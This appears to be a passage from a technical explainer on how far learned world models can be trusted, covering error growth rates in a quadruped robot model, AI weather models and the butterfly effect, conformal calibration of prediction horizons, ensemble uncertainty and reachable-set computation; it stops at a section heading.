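The starting point was a published system called the Robotic World Model. Its network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state. Each state is 45 numbers that describe the motion of the body and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. Each time step is a fiftieth of a second, and the system trains walking policies on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

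Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. The only released data were ten simulated 20-second episodes, all of the robot trotting on flat ground without falling. The main experiments trained on eight of these, about 8,000 steps, compared with six million for the original. Each held-out episode fits only two non-overlapping rollouts of 368 steps, so Singh counted it as two independent tests, although one could cut thousands of overlapping rollouts from the same data.

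Singh tested the main group of 97 models, 57 trained in various ways and 40 compressed copies, on four independent rollouts. For a larger group of 255 models, 200 of them compressed copies, Singh used every episode as held-out data once, which gave 20 rollouts. Singh also trained 38 models with other architectures. For each model, Singh measured the average error over the 45 numbers, each in units of its own standard deviation, and compared it with the error of a forecast that nothing changes.

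The growth rate came from Benettin's method, with the recorded joint commands as actions. It depended strongly on how many steps of its own predictions a model had to make in each training example:

| Steps predicted per training example | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (per second) | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

A gap more than triples over 100 steps at a growth rate of +0.61 per second and shrinks to about a sixteenth of its size at −1.38 per second. The rank correlation between training length and growth rate was −0.97 across the 15 models behind the table (three for each length).

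All 15 models were trained on the same recordings of the same robot. Under given commands the robot has only one growth rate, so most of these estimates must be wrong for the robot, and some must have the wrong sign. The estimates instead describe how each model amplifies or shrinks its own errors. One-step training never penalises a model for amplifying its own errors, but training on longer rollouts does.

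The accuracy results fit this explanation. Models trained to predict one step ahead had 14% less error after one step than models trained on eight-step rollouts, but 2.6 times as much error after 100 steps.

Most of the error probably came from new mistakes at each step, though, rather than from the growth of old ones. Singh also trained models with teacher forcing, in which every training prediction starts from the true previous state. These models also amplified gaps, and after 29 steps, or 0.58 seconds, they were worse than a forecast of no change. A rate of +0.61 per second multiplies a gap by only about 1.4 in that time, so growth can't account for most of the error unless it was much faster at the start.

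#### Choosing between models

A growth rate that is wrong for the robot could still help an engineer choose between models. Singh tested how well four checks ranked the models by their error after 100 steps. A rank correlation of +1 means a check puts the models in exactly the right order, and −1 means exactly the reverse.

| Check | Main group (97) | Larger group (255) | Multilayer perceptrons (13) | Recurrent state-space models (12) | Transformers (13) |
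|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error | +0.32 | +0.78 | −0.69 | +0.88 | −0.61 |
| Eight-step error | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.76 | +0.86 | +0.73 |
| Growth rate | +0.80 | +0.67 | +0.84 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
| Joint consistency | +0.95 | +0.96 | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.98 |

The last check tests whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. Like the growth rate, it requires no recording of what happened next. Its correlation in the main group fell from 0.95 to 0.83 when a policy, rather than the recording, supplied the commands.

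Singh decided in advance how to judge growth rate against one-step error. In the main group, growth rate did better by 0.48 (interval 0.20 to 0.79). This result did not replicate in the larger group, where one-step error did better by 0.12 (interval 0.03 to 0.22).

The difference probably comes from which models each group contains. The main group includes nine models trained one step ahead, which have low one-step errors, high long-run errors and positive growth rates. The growth rate identifies such models well. Most models in the larger group are compressed copies. Moderate pruning, which sets small weights to zero, increases a model's error without detectably changing its growth rate.

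Error measured eight steps ahead was a safer guide than the growth rate, which was not clearly better in the main group and was worse by 0.28 in the larger one. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow because many of the models share a parent and all share test data. With wider intervals that allow for this, 3 of Singh's 13 verdicts for the two groups become undecided.

#### Good rates with bad errors, and the reverse

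After 100 steps, 17 of the 97 models in the main group were less accurate than a forecast of no change, and 15 of those 17 had an error growth rate at or below zero. Certifying every model with shrinking errors would therefore have included nearly all of the 17. A negative rate is not itself a bad sign, since every model that Singh trained on rollouts of eight or more steps had one.

The published model was an exception in the other direction. Its growth rate was +0.70 per second, higher than the average for models trained one step ahead, yet its error after 100 steps was about half that of a forecast of no change. Its developers trained it on about 750 times as much data, possibly including the test episodes, so its low error may come partly from memorization.

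Singh also tested whether the growth rate could signal, at each step of a rollout, that the prediction had become worse than holding the last known state. Alarms like this are commonly scored by the probability that a randomly chosen bad step gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen good one. The growth rate scored 0.50, no better than chance. The number of steps since the start of the rollout scored 0.64, because later predictions tend to be worse.

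The study covers one robot, one gait and simulated data, so the numbers may not apply to other robots. However, the failures of the growth rate do not depend on this robot or gait, because any model can shrink its errors towards a wrong prediction. Singh also tested the published system's uncertainty estimates, and found that a lower prediction error did not ensure that policies trained in a model could walk.

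### When the model damps what the real system amplifies

The model that always places the ball at the top of the hill was an extreme case of a model that understates how fast errors grow in the real system. For a milder case, suppose the real cart multiplies a gap by 1.2 at each step and the model multiplies it by 0.8. If two carts start 1 millimetre apart, which is less than the position sensor can resolve, the real gap after 20 steps is 3.8 centimetres, but the model predicts a hundredth of a millimetre. If we based a horizon on the model's growth rate, we would treat the sensor error as harmless.

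A one-step test may not reveal this. For two states a distance $g$ apart, the real system produces a gap of $L_{\text{real}}\,g$ and the model one of $L_{\text{model}}\,g$. If each of the model's two predictions is off by at most $\delta$, the gaps can differ by at most $2\delta$, so

$$(L_{\text{real}} - L_{\text{model}})\,g \le 2\delta .$$

With $\delta$ equal to 1 centimetre and growth factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the condition holds for gaps up to 5 centimetres. A model that is accurate to a centimetre can therefore shrink every gap below 5 centimetres while the real cart widens it. A horizon based on the growth rate alone is not valid here, but a bound that also includes the one-step error is.

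Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, found a related insensitivity in DreamerV3, a widely used world model, trained on a simulated two-legged walker. They varied the ground friction from 1.7 down to 0.1. At 0.2, the walker's gait collapsed and its reward fell below half its normal value. They measured how far each step departed from constant-velocity motion. In the simulator, this departure increased as friction fell, but in the model's rollouts it showed no detectable trend. The model had to infer the friction from only five observations, covering less than one full stride, which may not have contained enough information.

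### Weather models and very small errors

Weather forecasting offers the clearest case of a model that does not reproduce the real system's error growth. AI weather models are transition models of the whole atmosphere, often with steps of 6 to 24 hours.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather, one of the first successful AI weather models. They started several forecasts from almost identical states, differing by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based simulation, the variance of the winds between such forecasts rises about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, because storm clouds amplify small disturbances quickly. In Pangu-Weather, small errors instead grew slowly from the start, as large ones do.

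The burst limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose an error takes four days to grow from a tenth of the tolerance to the full tolerance, two days from a hundredth to a tenth, one day from a thousandth to a hundredth, and so on. However small the starting error, it reaches the tolerance within $4 + 2 + 1 + \dots = 8$ days. If errors grew at a constant rate instead, every tenfold reduction in the starting error would add another four days, and the forecast could be extended indefinitely. The horizon formula assumes a constant rate, and errors in Pangu-Weather grow that way too.

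Selz and Craig's 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather again along with five other models. The physics-based simulations in the study had a predictability limit of 12 to 13 days for the chosen tolerance. Pangu-Weather and a much larger model, Aurora, had no fast early error growth and no such limit.

Two other models, GraphCast and GenCast, did show some fast early error growth, but it was spread across the map instead of concentrated where it was raining. Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise, probably from rounding errors. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, small errors grew quickly on a GPU, but this growth disappeared completely on a CPU, so estimates of how fast tiny errors grow in these two models partly reflect the hardware.

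Growth also depends on the direction of the disturbance. According to *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025), Pangu-Weather strongly damps random disturbances in its first step, but disturbances selected for fast growth grow from the start. A short test with random disturbances could therefore make the model look stable when it is not.

#### Why slow growth can come with better forecasts

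In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained networks on a version of Lorenz-96 in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the true growth rates fairly well. A network trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, had a growth rate about one-eighth of the true value. For the same starting error and tolerance, a horizon computed from that rate would be about eight times too long.

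Yet this network forecast the slow variables better, with errors about a seventh as large. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that it learns the average effect of the fast variables without predicting them, so errors in predicting the fast variables don't spread to the slow ones. The slow growth therefore helps the network forecast, but it makes estimates of the real system's sensitivity worse.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It has separate versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours per step. The 24-hour version lacks fast early growth and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version has rapid growth like that of the physics-based simulation, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

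Selz and Craig have a somewhat different explanation. They argue that a network cannot learn how such small disturbances grow because its training data are estimates of past weather, with errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. But the growth also disappeared with the Lorenz-96 data, which had no such errors. This suggests that leaving out small, fast processes is enough to cause the problem.

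Newer models generate a range of possible forecasts to represent uncertainty. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with a physics-based ensemble over five days in June and July 2021. At wavelengths of thousands of kilometres, the spread between forecasts grew realistically. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and did not catch up. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to reproduce fast growth at small scales. But at this scale the other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum. The comparison therefore could not show whether those three would amplify a smaller error.

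The missing growth seems to do little harm to present forecasts, because measurement errors are large and AI models amplify large errors at about the same rate as physics-based models do. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that the fast growth of small errors takes over when errors fall below about a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty. A horizon based on Pangu-Weather's growth rate could therefore be reasonable today but become too long if measurements improved more than tenfold.

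## Calibrating a horizon on held-out data

A growth rate computed from the model can miss most of the real error. Another approach is to run the model on recordings it was not trained on, measure its prediction errors, and choose a margin that would have been large enough in most cases. Split conformal prediction chooses this margin so that it covers the error with a stated probability. It works with any model, however poor, and needs no growth factor.

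### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose an engineer records 19 drives of the cart, each ten steps long, and runs the model on the same actions. The engineer scores each drive by the largest gap between the predicted and real positions, then takes the 18th smallest score, say 7 centimetres. On a new drive, the gap will stay within 7 centimetres for all ten steps with probability at least 90%.

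The proof is a counting argument. The new drive has a score too, though nobody knows it yet. If the 20 drives are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the other scores only if it is the largest or second largest of all 20, which has probability 2/20, or 10%. In general, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores has coverage $k/(n+1)$, a formula that *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses to compare such rules. The 17th smallest would have coverage of only 85%. For an error probability $\alpha$, the right choice is therefore

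$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

which gives $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$ for the cart. With fewer than nine drives, $k$ would be larger than $n$, and no finite bound has 90% coverage. For 99% coverage, the engineer would need at least 99 drives.

"Split" refers to keeping the calibration data apart from the training data. If the model had trained on the 19 drives, its errors on them would probably be smaller than on a new drive, and the new score would no longer be equally likely to have each rank. The argument also fails if the new drive comes from different conditions. *Robust Validation* (2020) notes that a change in the inputs alone is enough to make it fail.

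*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that the coverage holds for any score, even random noise, but that a bad score produces bounds too wide to use. The score can also be the horizon itself. If the engineer measures how many steps each of the 19 rollouts stays within the tolerance, the second-shortest of these horizons is a valid certificate, because a new rollout will stay within the tolerance for at least that many steps with probability at least 90%.

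This 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new drives. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be higher or lower than 90%. If the drives are independent and no two scores are equal, the coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a result that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vladimir Vovk. With 19 drives and $\alpha = 0.1$, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), so about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 drives, the coverage is usually between 88% and 92%.

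### From an error curve to a calibrated horizon

Wang's study of conformal trust horizons calibrates a whole curve instead of a single number. For each trained model, Wang estimates a one-step error $\hat\delta$ and a growth rate $\hat\lambda$, and combines them into a raw error curve:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}(H) = \hat\delta \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e^{\hat\lambda t}.$$

This curve looks like the bound for a constant growth factor $L = e^{\hat\lambda}$, but it is only an estimate. $\hat\delta$ summarizes many one-step errors, for example by their median, and some of those errors will be larger than $\hat\delta$. $\hat\lambda$ is an average rate, so it can miss temporary growth. The raw horizon is the largest $H$ at which the curve is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

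Calibration corrects the curve with a multiplier. For each calibration case $i$, Wang compares the raw horizon with the measured one, $H_i^{\text{meas}}$, and finds how much the curve has to be raised for the certificate to be no longer than the measured horizon. The raised curve must exceed the tolerance one step after that horizon, so the multiplier is

$$\Gamma_i = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_i(H_i^{\text{meas}}+1)}\right\}.$$

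For the cart, with a growth factor of 1.2, a one-step error of 1 centimetre and a tolerance of 10 centimetres, the raw horizon is 6 steps. If the measured horizon is only 4, the corrected curve must exceed the tolerance at step 5, where the raw curve is at 7.4 centimetres. A multiplier just above 1.34 is enough, so $\Gamma_i = 1.34$. If the measured horizon is 6 or more, no correction is needed and $\Gamma_i = 1$.

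These multipliers are the scores. Their $1-\alpha$ quantile, $\gamma_\alpha$, multiplies the curve in every new case, and the resulting horizon $H^{\text{conf}}$ satisfies

$$P\big(H^{\text{conf}} \le H^{\text{meas}}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for a new case exchangeable with the calibration cases. Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.1. Multiplying the curve by $\gamma_\alpha$ does not divide the horizon by $\gamma_\alpha$. For a cart with a one-step error of 1 millimetre, doubling the curve shortens the horizon from 16 steps to 13, not to 8.

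Ordinary calibration without a curve can predict the horizon about as well. *Certified World Models* compares several prediction methods on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system. A conformal quantile from ten real rollouts was typically off by a factor of 1.20, and a horizon computed from the learned model's growth rate by a factor of 1.26. The main advantage of the growth-rate method is that it needs no rollouts of the real system, which helps when they are hard to collect.

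### What the audit found

Wang started with 75 audit records, most of them apparently from models that predict how objects move when a robot pushes them. Of these, 25 had no valid result because training had failed or files were missing or unreadable. Wang excluded them before checking whether any certified horizon was too long, so the outcome could not influence the selection. The other 50 had no violations:

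| Group of audits | Audits | Violations | Median certified-to-measured ratio | Upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object shapes | 23 | 0 | 0.67 | 12.2% |
| Main configuration, Nvidia hardware | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 25.9% |
| Main configuration, Apple hardware | 8 | 0 | 0.67 | 31.2% |
| Candidate versions, Apple hardware | 9 | 0 | 0.67 | 28.3% |
| All | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 5.8% |

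Every raw horizon was already conservative, so every $\Gamma_i$ was 1, as was $\gamma_\alpha$, and calibration changed nothing. The median ratio of 0.67 suggests that the horizons could have been longer, but calibration couldn't lengthen them because Wang allows no multiplier below 1.

The certified horizons were between 1 and 8 steps, so the ratios are coarse. A ratio of 0.67 can mean 2 steps out of 3. The measured horizons may also have been capped. In a check on one model from a later 3D test, the measured horizons appear to have been 3, 8, 8 and 8 steps at four increasing tolerances, with certified horizons of 1, 2, 3 and 7. The repeated 8s suggest that measurement stopped at 8 steps. If so, some true horizons were longer than measured, and the certificates were more conservative than the ratios indicate.

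#### What counts as one audit

Each audit runs one trained model from many recorded starting states and summarizes the results as a single measured horizon for each tolerance. These horizons describe the model rather than any particular plan. For the TD-MPC2 models, Wang used the median over starting points from one episode.

If the summary horizon is a median, a certificate can pass an audit while many rollouts fail. Suppose 45 of 100 rollouts exceed the tolerance at step 3 and the other 55 stay within it for 6 steps. The median horizon is 6, so a certificate of 4 steps would count as conservative, but 45% of the plans would exceed the tolerance within those 4 steps. The 5.8% bounds how often a model's certified horizon exceeds its own summary horizon, and it gives very little information about the probability that the next plan fails.

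To get a probability for the next plan, an engineer would have to use individual rollouts as the cases, as with the 19 drives. Each rollout should come from a different episode, because rollouts that start moments apart in the same episode tend to succeed or fail together.

Wang divides audit-tolerance pairs between a calibration set and a test set. If pairs from the same audit are in both sets, the coverage applies to another tolerance for a model already used in calibration, not to a new model. This did not affect the multiplier, because all the scores were 1, but it is a reason not to read much into the fact that all 86 checks in the test set passed. Wang likewise treats the 50 audits as the main evidence, because checks within an audit are not independent.

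#### How much fifty clean audits prove

The 5.8% comes from a separate calculation, which does not depend on conformal prediction. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent audits all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 50$, the bound is 5.8%. Getting it below 1% would take at least 299 audits, about six times as many, with no failures, or at least 473 with one failure.

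The calculation assumes that the 50 audits are independent, and they probably are not. Judging by their labels, 27 are versions of one leading configuration run on different hardware. All 50 come from one researcher's code, and many of the models probably share training data. A flaw common to all the models in a group would make their audits pass or fail together. If the audits came in identical pairs, only 25 would be independent, and the bound would be 11.3%. In the extreme case where each of the four groups counted as a single audit, the bound would be 53%. The true figure is probably in between, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how strongly the results are correlated.

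The excluded records also limit the result to models that train successfully and pass Wang's stability checks, so an engineer would have to apply the same checks before relying on it.

### Average coverage and coverage at a given state

Even if each case is a plan, conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all plans. The failures could all fall in one group, such as the plans in which a robot arm touches something.

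Conditional coverage is the stronger property that an operator would want. For nearly every starting state and plan $x$, it requires

$$P\big(H^{\text{cert}} \le H^{\text{true}} \mid x\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

No method can provide useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the system. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result proved by Vladimir Vovk and later by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every point that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When states vary continuously, every state has zero probability of occurring exactly, so the expected length is infinite at almost every state.

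The proof relies on the gaps that finite data leave. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 calibration rollouts, none of which started within a micrometre of the state $x$. Suppose also that a second system behaves identically except within that micrometre, where the model's errors are enormous. The calibration data would almost certainly be the same for both systems, so the method would return the same error bound. A bound valid for both would have to cover the enormous errors, which could be arbitrarily large. The method can meet the requirement by returning an infinite bound 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise. For a horizon, an infinite error bound means certifying zero steps.

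A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Calibrating to 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would make up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. This requires at least 199 calibration cases and produces much wider bounds. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the groups can be arbitrary.

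Coverage within each group is easier to guarantee if the engineer names the groups in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each group separately, so a robot could have one multiplier for free motion and another for contact. Each group would need at least nine cases of its own for 90% coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, recommends aiming for approximate coverage at each point when there is enough data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists more recent approaches, including one by Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber that gives a relaxed local guarantee by covering a randomly shifted copy of the new case.

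Assumptions about the system can also remove the obstacle. For example, a known growth factor rules out a sudden jump in error between neighbouring states, and symmetry can extend a calibration to situations with no calibration data.

### How symmetry extends a calibrated horizon

Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table, then repeats this with the whole scene, including the push, turned by 90 degrees. The block's real path turns by 90 degrees too. If the model has the same symmetry, its predicted path also turns, so the distance between the predicted and real positions stays the same.

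Wang proves this for latent states. Let $g$ be a rotation, $\rho(g)$ its effect on latent vectors and $\sigma(g)$ its effect on actions. The model is equivariant, meaning that it respects the symmetry, if

$$\hat f(\rho(g)z,\ \sigma(g)a) = \rho(g)\,\hat f(z,a).$$

The encoder and the real dynamics must satisfy corresponding conditions, and $\rho(g)$ must leave the lengths of latent vectors unchanged. If the predicted and real latent states of the turned scene are $\rho(g)\hat z_t$ and $\rho(g)z_t$ at one step, the conditions make the same true at the next step. By induction, it holds throughout the rollout, and

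$$\|\rho(g)\hat z_t - \rho(g)z_t\| = \|\hat z_t - z_t\|.$$

The measured horizon is therefore the same for every rotation, and so is the certified horizon, because the multiplier is fixed. A certificate that is conservative for the original scene is conservative for all its rotations at once, so the probability of failure does not add up over rotations.

Checking a few basic symmetries is enough, because if the conditions hold exactly for a turn of 10 degrees, they hold for any number of such turns. If the symmetry is only approximate, the defect in the starting state can grow in proportion to the number of turns. Wang also stresses that symmetry keeps the error constant across rotations but does not make it small, so a model can be wrong by a metre in every direction.

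Gravity limits which rotations are symmetries of the dynamics. Turning a table about the vertical axis doesn't change how a block slides on it, but tilting the table can make the block slide off. Wang's claims about real dynamics therefore cover only rotation about the vertical. Even that symmetry can break if, for example, a wall stays in place while the rest of the scene turns, or a robot arm can reach farther on one side.

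Real networks are only approximately symmetric. Across 14 audits, Wang found that rotation changed the rollout error by a median of 1.1% and at most 4.1%. Even a change this small can shorten the horizon by a step. The cart's error bound after 6 steps is 9.9 centimetres, and a 4.1% increase would put it above the 10-centimetre tolerance.

#### With and without symmetry

Wang first tested what symmetry contributes on a flat, two-dimensional task and found that it made no difference. After calibration at one rotation, ordinary networks also had valid certificates at every rotation, whether or not they had been trained on rotated copies of the data.

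A 3D test with point clouds (sets of points that represent objects) did show a difference. Wang divided the rotations about the vertical axis into eight sectors, calibrated each model on one sector and tested it on others. There were three symmetric and three ordinary models, but one ordinary model had failed in training and Wang excluded it before the test.

| Model | Multiplier | Violations | Median certified-to-measured ratio |
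|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, run 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Symmetric, run 2 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.44 |
| Symmetric, run 3 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 1.94 | 40% | 1.20 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.38 |

For the first ordinary model, calibrating on one sector nearly doubled the error curve, but 40% of the certificates in other sectors were still too long. That share fell to 21% with two calibration sectors and 11% with four. These results do not contradict the conformal guarantee, because for an ordinary model a new sector is not exchangeable with the calibration sectors.

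The other ordinary model had no violations. Wang counts it as a failure because its median ratio of 0.38 was below a usefulness threshold of 0.4. But Wang describes 0.4 as the threshold that all three symmetric models meet, which suggests Wang chose it after seeing the results. Also, 0.38 is not much lower than 0.44. So the clear evidence for symmetry is one ordinary model that failed badly. The two kinds of model also had different network designs, so symmetry may not be the only cause.

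The eight sectors also provide weaker evidence for the symmetric models than eight independent tests would. If the symmetry is exact, every sector gives the same result, so passing in all of them confirms the symmetry but doesn't test the horizon further. An engineer without a symmetric model could calibrate in every sector, but would need more data. Wang also tried using certified horizons to choose a planner's horizon, but did not confirm a benefit.

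### The ANYmal D ensemble

Calibration can also start from a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. A follow-up to the published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of five output layers, or heads, that each predict the next state. The standard deviation across their predictions, called the spread, reduces the reward during policy training to discourage the policy from entering states that the model predicts badly.

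Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this spread on 20 non-overlapping rollouts. Over 100 steps, the spread's rank correlation with the error was +0.90. Part of this correlation arises because both tend to increase with time, but the spread also ranked errors better than a step counter did. When Singh held both the rollout and the step number fixed, the correlation was still +0.42.

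The predicted spread was far too small. If errors followed a normal distribution with the predicted standard deviation, 68% of them would be within one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% were. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one-step predictions, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps, so no single correction factor works for all three horizons.

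Singh identified three causes. First, the spread was too small even at the first step, before any error had accumulated. Second, each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so an error in the shared part affects all five predictions without making them disagree. Third, the released code averages the five predictions after each step and gives every head the average as its next input, which removes the disagreement that would otherwise build up. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised one-sigma coverage over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. In a separate comparison, the ratio of error to spread was about half as large for five independently trained models as for models with a shared network, but the independent models were still overconfident.

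Each head also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its own output, which the policy training does not use. For the released model, this was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The fault is in the training objective. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean $\mu$, and penalizes its squared distance from the true value $y$. The expected penalty is

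$$(\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

so the best choice of $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the data are. An ordinary likelihood objective would penalize overconfidence.

#### How far rescaling repaired it

Singh then gave each horizon its own multiplier, as in split conformal prediction. With multipliers fitted on nine of the ten released episodes and tested on the tenth, one-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons tested. Large errors were still too common, because a multiplier widens the predicted distribution without changing its shape. Over 100 steps, 16% of errors fell outside two sigma, about three times the expected 5%.

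The released model may also have trained on these ten episodes, since its developers did not record which data they used. For models that Singh trained, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on held-out ones. A multiplier fitted on training data would therefore be too small for new episodes.

The repair was less reliable on episodes the models had never seen. Singh tested 180 combinations of multiplier, held-out data and horizon, and coverage was close enough to the target in only 72. When Singh pooled the held-out data, coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, because combinations with too much coverage offset those with too little. Some of this scatter is expected when each combination has so little data.

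Even perfect one-sigma coverage would not certify a horizon. Singh checked coverage separately for each of the 45 numbers in the state at every step, so a rollout in which the robot's tilt is always wrong could still count as mostly covered. A horizon certificate would need one score per episode, such as the largest ratio of error to spread over all the numbers and steps that matter. With one score per episode, nine calibration episodes can support at most 90% coverage, and 95% coverage would require at least 19.

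## Computing reachable tubes for a learned model

Calibration on recorded drives gives a guarantee for a new drive drawn in the same way. To cover every starting state in a region, software has to follow the whole region forward through the model, which produces a reachable tube.

### Following a set of states forward

The computation begins with a set $\mathcal X_0$ that contains every possible starting state. For a fixed plan, it then repeats three operations:

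1. Bound the network's output by finding a set that contains $\hat f(x,a_t)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal X_t$.
2. Add a set $\mathcal D$ that contains every possible one-step model error. The result is $\mathcal X_{t+1}$.
3. Check whether $\mathcal X_{t+1}$ overlaps the unsafe set, and stop if it does.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal X_{t+1} \supseteq \hat f(\mathcal X_t, a_t) \oplus \mathcal D,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other.

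If the real state is in $\mathcal X_t$, the model's prediction from that state is in the bounded output set. The real next state differs from this prediction by a member of $\mathcal D$, so it is in $\mathcal X_{t+1}$. By induction, the real path stays in the tube. The argument requires $\mathcal D$ to contain the model error at every state in $\mathcal X_t$, including states nobody has recorded. When a correctly computed tube gives a false assurance, this premise has usually failed.

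Suppose the cart's position sensor is accurate to within 0.02 metres, so the bar of possible starting positions extends 0.02 to either side of the measured one. In one step, the model can stretch this to 0.024, and the model error adds 0.01. Over the first five steps, the half-width is 0.034, 0.051, 0.071, 0.095 and 0.124. With a clearance of 0.1, the certified horizon falls from 6 steps to 4. Replanning does not recover the two lost steps, because every new measurement has the same uncertainty. With a sensor accurate only to within 0.075, the half-width would reach 0.1 after one step.

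### Enclosures and why they swell

The simplest shape for enclosing a network's outputs is a box, with one interval per variable. Boxes take little computation, but they can grow even when the true set does not, a problem called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system turns its state by 45 degrees at each step. A square of states keeps its size as it turns, but the smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide. If the software keeps only that box, it must enclose the turned box in a still wider one at the next step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started and the box is 16 times as wide.

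A zonotope avoids it for linear motion. It is a set of the form

$$\{\,c + G\xi \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and each column of $G$ is a direction in which the state can vary. A matrix $A$ turns this into the zonotope with centre $Ac$ and directions $AG$, with nothing lost. However, adding the model error adds new columns at every step. A long computation has to merge some of them, which enlarges the set again.

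Neural networks are not linear, so the software also has to bound their nonlinear activation functions. A ReLU outputs its input $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For $x$ between −1 and 1, its output always lies between the lines $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$. On the same range, a tiny network that computes $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a true output range of −1 to 0. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. Bounding the ReLU with the two lines preserves the terms' shared dependence on $x$ and gives −1 to 0.5. This technique is called linear bound propagation. CROWN, a widely used method, applies it to whole networks by working back from the output to the input.

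A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. The ReLU's two lines have this form, as $x/2 + 1/4$ plus or minus $1/4$. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses this common form to pass sets between equations of motion and neural networks without converting them to boxes. For continuous motion, the software tries a remainder interval, substitutes the resulting set into the equations, and keeps the interval if the new remainder fits inside it. The resulting set covers every moment between two samples, so the clearance needs no extra margin for the car passing through a fence between steps.

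All of these enclosures still accumulate slack. If bounding the network's output overstated the width of the cart's bar by 10% at each step, the certified horizon would drop from 4 steps to 3. For a quadrotor, Shen and Chou divided the volume of their sets by the volume that dense sampling reached. With a learned model in discrete steps, the median ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.9 when they made the horizon five times as long. With continuous motion under a neural controller, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, and that figure excludes the 42% of cases in which the enclosure became infinite. Another tool, which uses only intervals, returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases over a horizon of just 10.

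Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps because a network is closer to linear over a small region. For the tiny network above, the bound becomes exact if the software handles negative and positive $x$ separately. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, using eight pieces reduced the volume from 92 to 28. But halving the range of each of $n$ variables produces $2^n$ pieces, so engineers must choose which variables to split. For a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, using 512 pieces reduced the computed horizontal range of the hand only from 0.84 to 0.74. Sampling 100,000 runs gave 0.48. Sampling can miss the extremes, so the true width is between 0.48 and 0.74.

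### Where the error set comes from

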